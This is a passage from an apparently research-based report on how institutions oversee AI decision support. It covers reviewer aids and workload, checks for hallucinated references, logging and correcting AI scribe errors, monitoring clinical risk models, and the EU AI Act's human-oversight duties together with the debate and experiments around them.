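Other trials are less favourable. Zhang and Kamali (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, found that on easy images the sets were no better than the model's top answer, or worse. The sets, especially small ones, helped somewhat with unfamiliar kinds of image. In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, the sets reliably contained the right class of cell changes but often added classes that the experts' own labels made unlikely.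 *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points to a more basic difficulty, the lack of a settled rule for how a person should best use a set such as Patient B's, which gives the doctor two diagnoses without showing which is likelier.

One solution is to forbid answers outside the model's prediction set. In a large experiment reported in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), people did better under this strict rule than when they could choose answers outside the set. But Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, point out that the rule makes some people fail on cases they would have got right alone. They offer a method to cap how often this happens, though it reduces accuracy somewhat. In a hospital, the strict rule would prevent a doctor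 from choosing the correct diagnosis when the model had left it out.

### Planted test errors and workload

An institution can find out how many errors its reviewers catch by secretly adding known mistakes to the work they review. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of bags. Planted errors could also keep reviewers alert, since someone who regularly finds mistakes has a reason to go on looking. That benefit is unproven for AI outputs. Experiments by Qazi, Dratsch, Beck and their colleagues used planted errors to measure people's performance, but did not test whether planting errors month after month makes staff more careful.

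Measuring how well a reviewer catches errors by planting some requires a fairly large number of them. If she catches 12 of 20, her true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. With 100 planted errors, the margin shrinks to about 10 points either way. The planted errors must also resemble the model's real ones. An office that planted only wrong digits in emissions figures would overestimate its reviewers' catch rate, because people missed far more of the figures that broke a reporting rule than of those with wrong digits. Someone must also remove every planted error before it reaches a patient or a record.

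Workload limits what any of these measures can do. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, people moved further towards the AI's estimate under time pressure. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a study of hospital radiologists in which two of three departments stopped using the AI's input because weighing it took too much effort. A reviewer with 420 outputs in a seven-hour day has one minute for each. If a proper check takes three minutes, she can check 140. The office could have her check the 140 least certain outputs and record the other 280 as unchecked, which would at least be more honest than counting all 420 as reviewed. No experiment has established how many outputs a reviewer can safely check in a day, and the number would differ between scans and invoices.

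### Which measures reduce only the wrong acceptances?

In one tissue experiment, the general warning cut errors on the samples that the AI mislabelled from 30% to 17%, while errors on equally close samples that the AI labelled correctly stayed at 6%. But when Vicente and Matute repeated the test, the warning had almost no benefit while the AI was on. The task was also so easy that people who ignored the AI lost nothing, which is seldom true of a difficult diagnosis.

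Forcing designs reduce wrong acceptances more reliably, but they probably also lead reviewers to reject some right answers. The trial with 400 people is consistent with this, since measures that added friction changed how much people relied on the AI without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Forcing designs make most sense where a model is often wrong or where missing an error is far worse than making a needless correction.

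The most promising aids give reviewers new information about the particular case, such as a source they can open, a path they can trace or a rating from an independent check. The second trial by Qazi and colleagues is the strongest evidence for this among physicians, but its result is an overall score from a test in which half of the recommendations were wrong. The ratings could have helped physicians only when the recommendation was wrong, and made them somewhat less accurate when it was right. That loss would matter much more at an ordinary error rate, where most recommendations are right. A hospital should therefore test the ratings on its own mix of recommendations and count both how often physicians accept wrong ones and how often they reject right ones.

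## How can an institution keep errors out of its records and data?

Even with good aids, reviewers miss some errors, so institutions also need measures that don't depend on anyone's alertness. The simplest is to have software look up every reference in a document before it goes out.

### Does the source exist?

A reference checker extracts the title of each cited work and searches for it in large publication databases. It accepts close matches, so that spelling mistakes don't matter, and passes any title it can't find to a person.

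A person needs to check the references that software can't find, because most of them are real. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. After the software had repaired badly extracted titles, 1.54% still had no match. The researchers estimate that 0.27% of references in biomedical journals were invented in August 2025. If the unmatched references were distributed randomly, a paper with 50 references would have a 54% chance of containing at least one, so a journal that automatically rejected such papers would turn away about half of its honest authors.

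ICLR, a large AI conference, had this problem when it checked its 19,525 submissions for 2026. Its software flagged, for example, references to papers in other languages whose titles the authors had translated into English. At least three people therefore looked at each flagged submission. The conference rejected those with confirmed fake references and let authors appeal. ICLR (2026) describes the procedure but does not count these rejections separately.

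The best evidence that automated reference checks catch what experts miss comes from ACL, a conference on language technology. Its reviewers had already found many invented references in 2026 submissions. A final automated check of the accepted papers then found more than 100 that cited nonexistent works. People confirmed the findings, and ACL rejected those papers. Nobody knows how many invented references the final check missed.

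Software can also match a reference to the wrong journal. In *Measuring Citations to Predatory Journals at Scale*, Florath (2026) audited a tool that flags references to journals suspected of publishing almost anything for a fee. Of the references the tool had first labelled as clear cases, 19.6% had been matched, by name alone, to evidence about an unrelated journal.

The databases are also becoming less trustworthy. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that don't exist. Their checker accepted a title if several papers had cited it, so a fake cited that often would have passed. It is safer to look for the work itself, for instance on the journal's website.

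Another method is to compare the references that different models suggest. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), keeping only references that at least three models suggested raised accuracy from 16.5% to 95.6%. There are countless ways to invent a title, so agreement is more informative here than on a multiple-choice question, where two models can easily pick the same wrong answer. But the filter also removes real works that only one model suggested.

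### Does the source support the claim?

None of these checks would catch a citation to a real article that doesn't support the claim, as in three of the American health department's footnotes on "body literacy". Zhao and colleagues consider this fault more common than invented titles and harder to detect. Tay, who heads data services at a Singapore university library, finds that research tools that retrieve real papers almost never invent references but still cite papers for claims those papers don't support.

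Someone therefore has to open the source and compare it with the sentence that cites it. If authors must give a page number for each claim, this takes minutes instead of an hour. An office that can't check everything can check a random sample and send the whole document back if it finds an error. At least six of the 67 references in South Africa's withdrawn AI policy were fake, so looking up 20 at random would have had an 89% chance of finding at least one. An error in the sample shows that the drafters were careless, but someone still has to find the other errors.

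### Rules and penalties

Scientific publishing had few defences against invented references when the problem grew. Moderators at arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, reject unsuitable submissions but don't systematically check references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references got past them. Peer review also missed most non-existent references. In 2,241 biology papers posted online before publication, 85.3% of them were still in the journal version. The true figure may be a little lower, because some of these references may be real works that nobody had a reason to remove.

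In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a model's output. The examples quoted by 404 Media include hallucinated references and leftover chatbot comments offering to make changes. The high standard of proof protects honest authors, but it also means the ban mostly catches careless ones. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but warned that arXiv may be unable to enforce it at scale (Times Higher Education, *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, 2026). By November, arXiv had also decided to limit how many papers one person can submit (Jones, *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?*, 2026).

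The *Lancet* journals use software to flag references that it can't verify, and their editors reject papers with hallucinated references, even after initially accepting them. Sabine Kleinert, who is responsible for research integrity at the journals, described these practices in an interview with 林 (2026), *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*. She concedes that current tools can't reliably detect the most realistic fakes.

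A Chinese journal, *Science Technology and Engineering*, adopted a stricter rule in October 2026. According to 岳 (2026), in *人工智能虚构史料、伪造文献频现，多家期刊声明抵制*, the journal counts a real reference as forged if the author deliberately misrepresents its content. It retracts published papers with forged references and refuses further work from all their authors for three to five years, or permanently. This is one of the few rules that cover claims the cited work doesn't support, though an editor must still notice them.

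Courts mainly hold lawyers responsible for checking what they file. Some American judges have required a certificate since 2023, when Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, told lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a filing or that a person had checked its output. A certificate reminds lawyers to check and makes it harder for them to plead ignorance, but a lawyer who has checked nothing can still sign one. Penalties can be heavy. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, mentions an order for more than $110,000 against lawyers who had submitted 15 non-existent cases and eight invented quotations.

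There is no good evidence yet that any of these rules has reduced the number of invented references people submit. Charlotin was still adding about five court cases a day to his list in October 2026. The penalties may still have helped, because lawyers' use of AI has also grown and there might have been even more cases without them. Zhao and colleagues' data on research papers end in August 2025, before the new rules.

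Even if fake references fell in 2026, it would be hard to credit the rules, because the models have also improved. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated a 2023 experiment in which 55% of GPT-3.5's references were fake. Recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented any, but some other models still did. A fair test of the rules would compare journals with and without a strict rule over the same months.

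### Marking and logging what a model wrote

No outside database covers a hospital's notes, so the hospital has to keep its own means of checking them. Gitau (*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, 2026) recommends that clinicians explicitly confirm an AI's recommendation before it enters the medical record, and that hospitals audit patterns of error. Akhil Vaid, who led the simulations of retraining in intensive care, wants health systems to track every patient whose care a model's predictions affected (University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*). Neither Gitau nor Vaid has tested whether these measures reduce errors.

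Entries that a model wrote are the easiest to mark. Each sentence should carry the mark, not only the document, or the mark will be lost when somebody copies the sentence into another note. It is harder to mark entries that a person wrote under a model's influence. If a doctor sees a model's score of 5% and types "low risk of infection", only a log of what was on her screen would show where the judgement came from.

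| What the hospital logs | What it can do later |
|---|---|
| Model version | Find every output of a faulty version |
| Original input, such as the audio of a consultation | Run a corrected version on the same case |
| The model's output | See exactly what the reviewer saw |
| What the reviewer did | Separate errors that somebody corrected from errors that went through |
| Where the document went | Send a correction to everyone who received it |

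Suppose an update to a clinic's AI scribe makes it leave out drug allergies that patients mention in the last minute of a consultation. The clinic discovers the fault a month later.

1. Staff search the log for the faulty version and find 4,000 notes.
2. They run the repaired version on the saved audio. It finds a missing allergy in 120 notes.
3. They compare the scribe's drafts with the notes the doctors signed. The doctors had added the allergy themselves in 70 cases, which leaves 50.
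4. They phone those 50 patients to confirm the allergy, because the repaired version can also mishear.
5. They correct the 50 notes and notify every hospital and pharmacy that received one.

Without the audio, the clinic would have to contact 4,000 patients. If it also hadn't logged the version, it might not know which month's patients to contact.

To protect patients' privacy, a clinic could keep the audio for only a few months, long enough to find most faults. It would need to measure how long that takes, and a fault found after the audio is deleted would be much harder to repair.

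Michigan's unemployment agency did something like this recall when it reviewed its fraud findings. It could show how much more often the automatic findings were wrong only because its records separated them from the findings an investigator had handled.

### Why corrections don't reach every copy

Correcting a file doesn't change copies of it. The surgeon who copied "no drug allergies" into an assessment has a separate file that isn't linked to the original, and has no reason to check the original again. The clinic may not know the copy exists. Nobody controls most copies of a medical note the way Westlaw and Lexis controlled most copies of the fake *Varghese* opinion.

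Publishing a correction often fails to stop an error from spreading. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test in which 21 chatbots tried to find the retracted papers in a list of 132 publications. They were unreliable and gave different answers to the same question. A researcher who asks a chatbot for literature could therefore get a paper that its journal withdrew years ago. Newer models that search the web may do better.

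Some people learn of errors involving their work only because someone chooses to tell them. In March 2026, the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to Sarah Richardson, a professor, about a hallucinated citation involving her work (Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026)). An editor can do this for a few papers but hardly for the 146,932 invented references that Zhao and colleagues estimate for 2025. Researchers who audited biomedical papers have called for automated screening of published work as well as checks before publication, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*.

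An institution can make errors easier to correct by storing each fact in one place instead of copying it. If every note displays the patient's allergies from one shared entry, correcting that entry corrects all the notes. This doesn't fix letters already sent, and it makes a mistake in the shared entry more dangerous because the mistake appears in every note.

### Why a good model can seem to get worse

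A hospital needs more than accurate records to judge a model that predicts illness, because successful treatment makes correct warnings look like false alarms.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, demonstrated this in a simulation using a published model and its patient data. Whenever the model predicted a bad outcome for an untreated patient, the simulation gave treatment with one chosen probability, and the treatment prevented the outcome with another. As both probabilities approached 100%, the measured AUROC fell sharply, although the model and its predictions stayed the same.

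Suppose a model raises alerts for 100 of 1,000 patients. Without the alerts, 40 of those 100 would deteriorate, along with 20 of the other 900. Doctors respond to the alerts and prevent 20 of the 40 cases.

| Measure | Model's real accuracy | What the hospital measures |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an alert who deteriorate | 40% | 20% |
| Deteriorating patients who had an alert | 67% | 50% |
| Patients without an alert who stay well | 97.8% | 97.8% |
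| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.71 |

The AUROC falls because the 20 rescued patients had high scores but stayed well. The third row doesn't change, because doctors responded only to alerts.

### Hiding the score from some patients' doctors

The most direct remedy is a comparison group whose doctors don't see the model's output.

1. The software calculates a score for everyone.
2. It hides the score for a random 5% of patients, who get the usual care.
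3. The hospital logs which scores it displayed, what the doctors did and what happened to the patients.
4. Analysts measure the model's accuracy only among patients whose scores were hidden.
5. They compare outcomes in the two groups to see whether the model helps.

The patients whose scores are hidden must be chosen at random. If doctors chose them, they might pick the healthiest. Even a random group has a weakness, because doctors who have learned how the model tends to score patients may judge patients without a score the same way.

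Ansari and colleagues object on ethical grounds that once a model is part of standard care, hiding its scores can put patients at risk or deprive them of resources. The invented model prevents 20 cases per 1,000 patients, so if 1,000 scores were hidden each year, about 20 more people would deteriorate.

But the hospital doesn't know this number until it has made the comparison, and its model might be harmful, like the one in the radiotherapy example. This argument is convincing when a model is new or has just changed substantially. It gets weaker as evidence of benefit accumulates, so a hospital should decide in advance when the hiding will stop.

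A hospital that hides fewer scores risks less harm but learns less about how well the model works. If it hid the scores of 1,000 patients, about 60 of them would deteriorate, and the estimate that the model catches 67% of those cases would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The hospital could always display very high scores, but it would then learn little about the patients for whom the model matters most.

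### Estimating accuracy when everyone gets a score

If a hospital won't hide scores from doctors, it can check the model's accuracy on patients whom doctors chose not to treat, since treatment hasn't changed their outcomes. But these patients mostly have low scores, and their number and mix change as doctors come to trust the model. In *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) therefore compare predictions with outcomes separately at each level of risk. If 20% of untreated patients with a score of 20% used to deteriorate and now 30% do, the model has probably become less accurate.

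This works under either of two assumptions. The first is that, among patients with the same score, the doctors' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to who would have deteriorated without treatment. That often fails, because doctors also look at the patient. If they treat those who look sickest, perhaps only 12% of the untreated group will deteriorate, which is lower than the rate for all patients with that score if none were treated. The second assumption is that the gap between these two rates stays constant, in which case a rise from 12% to 22% still reveals a change.

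Feng and colleagues detect small but lasting errors by adding up the differences between expected and observed outcomes, patient by patient, and raising an alarm when the total passes a limit. They tested the method in simulations and on a risk model's data from the COVID-19 pandemic. Ansari and colleagues note that the method becomes less effective when clinicians trust the model more. It also detects that something has changed but doesn't measure how accurate the model is now.

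Ansari and colleagues instead calculate the accuracy the model would have had if nobody had acted on it.

effect of model = (effect of treatment × share treated now) − (effect of treatment × share treated before)

true share of alerts that are correct = measured share − (effect of model ÷ share of patients with an alert)

Suppose that in the invented hospital, treatment lowers a patient's risk by 25 percentage points, and the model raised the share of patients treated from 4% to 12%. The model's effect is −0.25 × 0.08 = −0.02, or 20 fewer cases per 1,000 patients. The corrected share is 0.20 + (0.02 ÷ 0.10) = 40%, which is right.

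The answer depends heavily on the estimated effect of treatment. If the hospital believed treatment lowered risk by only 15 points, the answer would be 32%. Estimating the effect from ordinary records is difficult because doctors are more likely to treat sicker patients, and no test can rule out distortion from an unrecorded difference between treated and untreated patients. The method closely recovered the true accuracy in simulations, but Ansari and colleagues have not tried it on a model in use whose true accuracy was known. It also requires one prediction per patient, so it doesn't suit a system such as Toronto's CHARTwatch, which updates its scores every hour.

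When a hospital retrains a model, it can leave out patients who had an alert and stayed well. This seemed to help in the simulation by Colacci and colleagues. However, it removes many high-risk patients from the data, and a hospital with few of them may have too little data left to retrain the model.

### Silent trials, gradual launches and a rule for stopping

A hospital gets its cleanest measurement of a model before launch, by running a *silent trial*. In this common type of trial, the software records the model's outputs without showing them to staff. The hospital can then see how accurate the model is on local patients and use the results to help choose a cut-off. It can't learn from the trial whether doctors will follow incorrect alerts or how the model will affect later data.

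A gradual launch can answer some of those questions. If a hospital switches the model on in two wards at a time, in random order, the wards still waiting serve as a comparison group, and nobody permanently loses access to a useful model. A software fault also affects fewer patients, just as Amsterdam's pilot limited how many people its welfare model could wrongly flag.

Before the hospital comes to depend on the model, it should decide what would make it stop using it. One useful trigger is the share of patients without an alert who deteriorate, because successful treatment of patients with alerts doesn't distort it. In the invented hospital that share is 20 in 900, or 2.2%. If the rule were to switch the model off at 4%, or 36 in 900, chance alone would seldom trigger it. If the share rose because staff had begun to neglect patients without alerts, the hospital would still have good reason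 to stop using the model, even though its accuracy was not at fault. The hospital would need another trigger for false alarms, such as the share of patients with an alert.

The rule also has to include a plan for how staff will work without the model and the name of someone who can switch it off that day. Otherwise, complaints may end up with people who can't act on them, as they did in Michigan.

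## Does a legal duty of human oversight stop these errors?

In Michigan, the staff who heard complaints about false fraud findings had no power to act on them. To prevent this, European law requires institutions to appoint people who understand an AI system and can overrule it, but it can't ensure that these people notice errors.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places detailed duties on *high-risk* systems. Such systems include software that sorts CVs or scores loan applicants, according to the European Commission's guide to the law, *AI Act*.

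Under Article 14, the developer must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Participants in the tissue experiments showed that awareness may not be enough.

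Article 26 covers the consuming institution, which the Act calls the *deployer*. It must:

- choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them;
- monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months;
- suspend the system and alert the developer and the authorities if it seems to endanger people's health, safety or rights;
- report any serious incident immediately, first to the developer and then to the authorities.

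The developer then has up to 15 days to make its own report under Article 73, or ten if someone has died. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. But someone has to recognise the incident first. When the invented hospital sends its 84-year-old patient home, the software has run normally and a doctor has made the decision, so it may not occur to anyone to report it.

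*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) criticises how the Act divides the work of oversight. The developer chooses the oversight measures but may know little about the setting where people will use the system, and the Act doesn't require the developer and the institution to cooperate on the measures beforehand. Article 14 also concentrates on technical features and doesn't explicitly mention how the institution should organise the work. For example, a developer can add a button for rejecting a score, but only the hospital can give a doctor enough time to judge whether the score should be rejected.

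For systems that identify people from a distance, such as face matching, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. National lawmakers can exempt the police if they consider this disproportionate. Separate checks are important because pairs working together in Skitka's simulated cockpit did no better than one person. Even then, both people may make the same mistake if they see the same convincing lookalike.

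None of the duties in Articles 14 and 26 applies yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late, as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

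The amendments left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but softened a general duty to train staff. Article 4 used to require institutions to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Under the new text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), institutions must "take measures to support" this knowledge but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

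### When does a person's approval count?

Article 22 of an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that relies solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but in those cases the person can usually demand human intervention and contest the decision.

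The word "solely" leaves a loophole, since an institution could have an employee approve every output. Europe's data protection authorities have tried to close it. In guidance cited by Corrêa and colleagues, they call such approval a "token gesture" unless the employee has the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's highest court closed another gap in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a poor score for someone whom a lender then refused a loan. The agency could say it had only produced a number, and the lender could say its own staff had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 may therefore not apply if loan officers often depart from the score, even for bad reasons.

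Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain hiring software to have it independently audited for racial and gender bias every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The law doesn't require anyone to oversee individual decisions. It covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools qualify.

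### Green's objection

Ben Green, an American researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that such policies can do more harm than having none.

He starts from evidence that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. They follow wrong advice, and when they overrule an algorithm they often make the result worse. A rule that relies on them therefore offers little protection. The rule also makes a flawed system look safe, so an agency may adopt software it would otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, the agency and the developer can blame the employee who approved the output, although that employee didn't choose the software and had no realistic chance of catching its mistake.

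Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm for a decision before they adopt it, and to produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. He then wants the public to be able to review and reject the plan. This would reverse the burden of proof, because today critics usually have to show that the oversight has failed. Green doesn't propose removing people from decisions.

Experiments on automation bias support the first step of his argument. The second step, that oversight rules encourage agencies to adopt bad systems, is plausible but much harder to test, because nobody can observe what an agency would have bought without the rule.

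### Replies to Green

Walter (2023), in *Human Oversight Done Right*, agrees that reviewers are often unreliable but points to cases where they helped. In a 2020 study by De-Arteaga and colleagues, staff in an American child welfare service overruled many of the scores that a technical fault had made wrong. This is a good reason not to give up on oversight everywhere. But Walter also cites a study by Stevenson and Doleac, which found that American judges would have jailed considerably fewer people, without making the public less safe, if they had followed an algorithm's recommendations instead of overruling them.

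Walter wants the law to require a test for each high-risk use. The simplest version compares the results with human oversight to the AI's results alone. Suppose a model gets 80 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and reviewers correct 30 of those errors but also overturn 40 correct decisions. Oversight would then have raised the number of errors from 80 to 90.

errors with oversight = 80 − 30 + 40 = 90

Under Walter's proposal, the institution could not rely on these reviewers as a safeguard, even though a manager who counted only the 30 corrections would think they were useful. Walter presents this proposal as an alternative to Green's, but both want evidence that oversight works before anyone relies on it. The main difference is that Green also asks whether an agency should use the algorithm at all, and wants the public to have a say.

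Corrêa and colleagues defend human oversight for reasons that may not show up in an error count. They argue that a person, unlike an AI, can be held responsible and can respond to circumstances that the data leave out, as when a teacher discovers that a failing student has a learning disability. Their argument is strongest when the reviewer meets the person concerned, because an employee who sees only a score and a few boxes on a screen has little more information than the model.

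Reviewers who are legally responsible for a decision may still regard it as the machine's. A study by Ghasemaghaei and Kordzadeh found that people don't necessarily feel guilty when they follow a biased algorithm, perhaps because they see it as an authority.

### The European Commission's experiment

Researchers at the European Commission tested whether professionals would stop an AI from discriminating. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the final results, and a conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes the design in more detail.

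First, 528 people in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. They had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could, which measured how well they would do if hired. They also received a loan of 100 units that grew to 300, and chose how much to return. The researchers used these results to train models that predicted who would perform well or repay. The *fair* models ignored gender and nationality. The *generic* models used both, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat.

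In summer 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The researchers randomly gave 474 of them the fair AI, 477 the generic one and 460 no AI. Participants saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Those with an AI also saw an overall grade and a grade for each characteristic it used, so the generic AI could show "Male" marked with two pluses and "Female" with two minuses. The researchers told these participants that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if the applicants they chose performed well or repaid more, but nothing extra for treating applicants equally.

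Participants followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one and rated the two as equally fair. They did so even though they had been given a warning and could see the grades, which is much more information than most reviewers get.

But participants didn't follow either AI very often. Even when the AI's grades differed most, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Early summaries of the project described this differently. In a conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues reported that people followed the advice in 55% of cases, while the EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reported that they "largely ignored" it. In the final report, the 55% refers to the strongest recommendations, so "largely ignored" is more accurate.

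The advice still had some effect. Without AI, participants as a whole slightly favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the preference for Germans did not. It is unclear why only one changed, since the fair AI ignored both gender and nationality. The generic AI strengthened the preference for Germans. The final report is inconsistent about the generic AI's effect on gender. The summary describes a new bias against women, while the detailed results show a weaker preference for women overall and a bias against them among male participants.

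In all three groups, the more strongly participants had said beforehand that they preferred a certain gender or nationality, the more often they chose it, and neither AI consistently weakened or strengthened this link. Article 14 contains a warning to overseers about relying too much on a system, but none about overruling a fair recommendation because of their own prejudice.

The experiment also allows a version of Walter's test, because the researchers knew how every applicant had performed.

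| Average result | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring: correct sums by the chosen applicant | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Hiring: correct sums by the AI's choice | | 61.2 | 64.8 |
| Lending: amount the chosen applicant repaid | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Lending: amount the AI's choice repaid | | 114.9 | 119.8 |

Oversight fails this test on performance, since participants with an AI did hardly better than those without one and worse than the AI alone. The AI's measured lead over the participants is probably too large, because the researchers tested the models on the same applicants they were trained on. The result on discrimination is more mixed. Participants ignored most of the generic AI's advice and so let through only part of its bias, but they also let through only part of the fair AI's good advice.

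### What the professionals said

The researchers later interviewed 13 of the participants. Most were positive about AI as a tool for processing data but trusted themselves more than AI to judge people, especially in interviews. They asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule a recommendation and for feedback on how earlier decisions had turned out.

Several said they would put their employer's instructions first, even if these favoured some groups. One asked whose perspective they were supposed to take, and added: "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." An overseer who thinks like this may notice that a recommendation is discriminatory and still see no reason to reject it. Training in how the AI works would not change that, but an instruction from the employer might.

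The interviewees were volunteers, and people may not describe their own oversight accurately. In the main experiment, participants who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it than other participants. An institution therefore can't rely on overseers' own accounts to find out whether its oversight works.

The experiment supports Green's claim that a reviewer with information and full authority may not filter out a model's bias. It doesn't support the idea that reviewers approve everything, and it didn't test whether oversight rules shift blame. Defenders of oversight can fairly reply that the participants had no guidance, no feedback and only 12 decisions to learn from. A bank could provide guidance, feedback and more practice, but it would then need to check whether they helped.

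### Tests, appeals, liability and audits

Some evidence suggests that feedback would help. Walter describes an experiment by Biermann, Horton and Walter in which feedback on past decisions improved people's performance and their ability to spot a biased algorithm. Explaining the algorithm also helped more people spot the bias but did not improve their decisions on average. Feedback is harder to provide in practice, because a bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. The same problem limits Walter's mandatory test. There is no evidence yet on whether requiring such tests reduces errors, and the AI Act does not clearly require them.

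Another approach is to let the affected person find the error. The GDPR gives people a right to contest a decision, and Article 86 of the AI Act entitles them to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in certain decisions about them. These rights help most when the person knows something the institution doesn't, such as what they earned in a particular fortnight, and less when, for example, a rejected job applicant doesn't know how the other candidates were graded. Appeals may also catch few errors, as in Michigan, where most of the people wrongly accused of fraud never appealed. An appeal may also correct one case and leave the method in place, as happened with Robodebt.

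Liability could give institutions and developers a financial reason to prevent errors. Corrêa and colleagues note that the AI Act doesn't directly regulate who must compensate victims. A separate EU directive on product liability treats software as a product if it is placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A developer may have to pay if a defect in its software injures someone or damages their property, but the directive doesn't cover the loss of a job or a loan. There is little evidence on whether liability reduces AI errors. Penalties for lawyers who cite invented cases have not visibly stopped the practice.

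Independent audits have had the clearest successes. Outside researchers found that Epic's first sepsis model missed most cases, and that a program for allocating extra care underestimated how ill Black patients were. The second program's manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a version that removed most of the bias. But these researchers chose what to study and had access to the data, which a legal duty doesn't guarantee. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers under New York City's law and found published audits from only 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer that decides its software isn't covered doesn't have to publish anything.

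An audit of the model alone would also have missed part of the problem in the Commission's experiment. The fair AI ignored nationality, so it would have passed a check for whether it used protected characteristics, but the people using it still favoured Germans. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore recommend auditing the final decisions and recording why reviewers overrule the AI. The amended AI Act makes such audits somewhat easier. Article 4a now lets deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect bias, though it does not require them to check for it.
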